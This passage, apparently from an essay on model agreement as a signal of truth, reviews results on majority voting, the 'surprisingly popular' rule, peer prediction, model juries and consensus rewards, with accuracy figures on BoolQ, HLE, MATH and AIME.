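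Neither majority votes nor four more elaborate rules consistently beat a single answer. On BoolQ, a single answer was right 72.0% of the time on average across the models, and a vote over one model's 25 answers was right 73.6%. On HLE, the figures were 19.7% and 18.9%. On future events, every rule did about as well as chance. The tests were small, with 100 questions from each source except HLE, which had 35, so they could easily have missed gains of a few points. But using 25 times as much computation clearly didn't produce a large improvement.

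The HLE result needs careful interpretation, because guessing between two options would be right half the time. The exam's creators kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the exam collects shared mistakes by design. The result shows that agreement can be badly misleading, but not how often it misleads on ordinary questions.

One of the rules, called "surprisingly popular", resembles peer prediction in that people predict what others will say. It picks the answer that gets more votes than people expected. Suppose 80% of a group wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of the group to agree. The other 20% know the right answer but expect 80% to choose Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is then 92%, and since it gets only 80% of the votes, the rule rejects it. This requires a minority that knows the truth and anticipates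 the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of models rarely contain such a minority. Their models predicted each other's answers well, but their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

The researchers also asked models to choose between A, B, C and D after reading a string of random characters. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it corrects for a general preference for one letter.) In the yes-or-no example, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that two models give the same answer 67.5% of the time. If the expert couldn't predict these choices from the string, the peer prediction reward for them would be 0.090 bits, almost as much as the 0.096 bits for honest answers that are right 80% of the time.

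Other results favour agreement. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem, and consensus across different models helped to choose among the answers. On every benchmark that still left room for improvement, this was the best method that didn't use the correct answers. On one of the seven benchmarks, it was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a vote among Qwen's own answers and 30.0% for a single model acting as a checker. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes the benefit to models making different errors, and finds that their shared errors limit accuracy.

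Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that sampling many answers helps in maths because a separate checker can filter out the wrong ones, not because agreement signals truth. The jury results and Zuo and colleagues' training gains are evidence against this, since neither used such a checker. A better explanation is that open-ended problems have many possible wrong answers, so answers that match are more likely to be right. Two-option questions, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider the most favourable case for voting, are closer to the least favourable case for treating agreement as a sign of truth, because any two wrong answers match.

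Even in maths, a model's wrong responses can cluster on one answer. When a model's most common answer to a MATH problem was wrong, that answer accounted for 65% to 87% of its wrong responses, compared with 20% to 63% on AIME. A consensus reward would therefore reinforce most of the wrong responses to those MATH problems. The reward does less harm on MATH than on AIME because such problems are less common there, making up 4% to 26% of MATH problems depending on the model.

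Discussion doesn't make agreement a more reliable sign of truth. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) finds that some groups of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters reach confident agreement on false claims through discussion, and that how the models are connected does little to predict the outcome. The paper suggests testing pairs of models on claims known to be false before using them in a group. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues propose also using models' skill at predicting each other to flag questions where a shared mistake is likely, so that the system looks up the answer or leaves the question to someone else.
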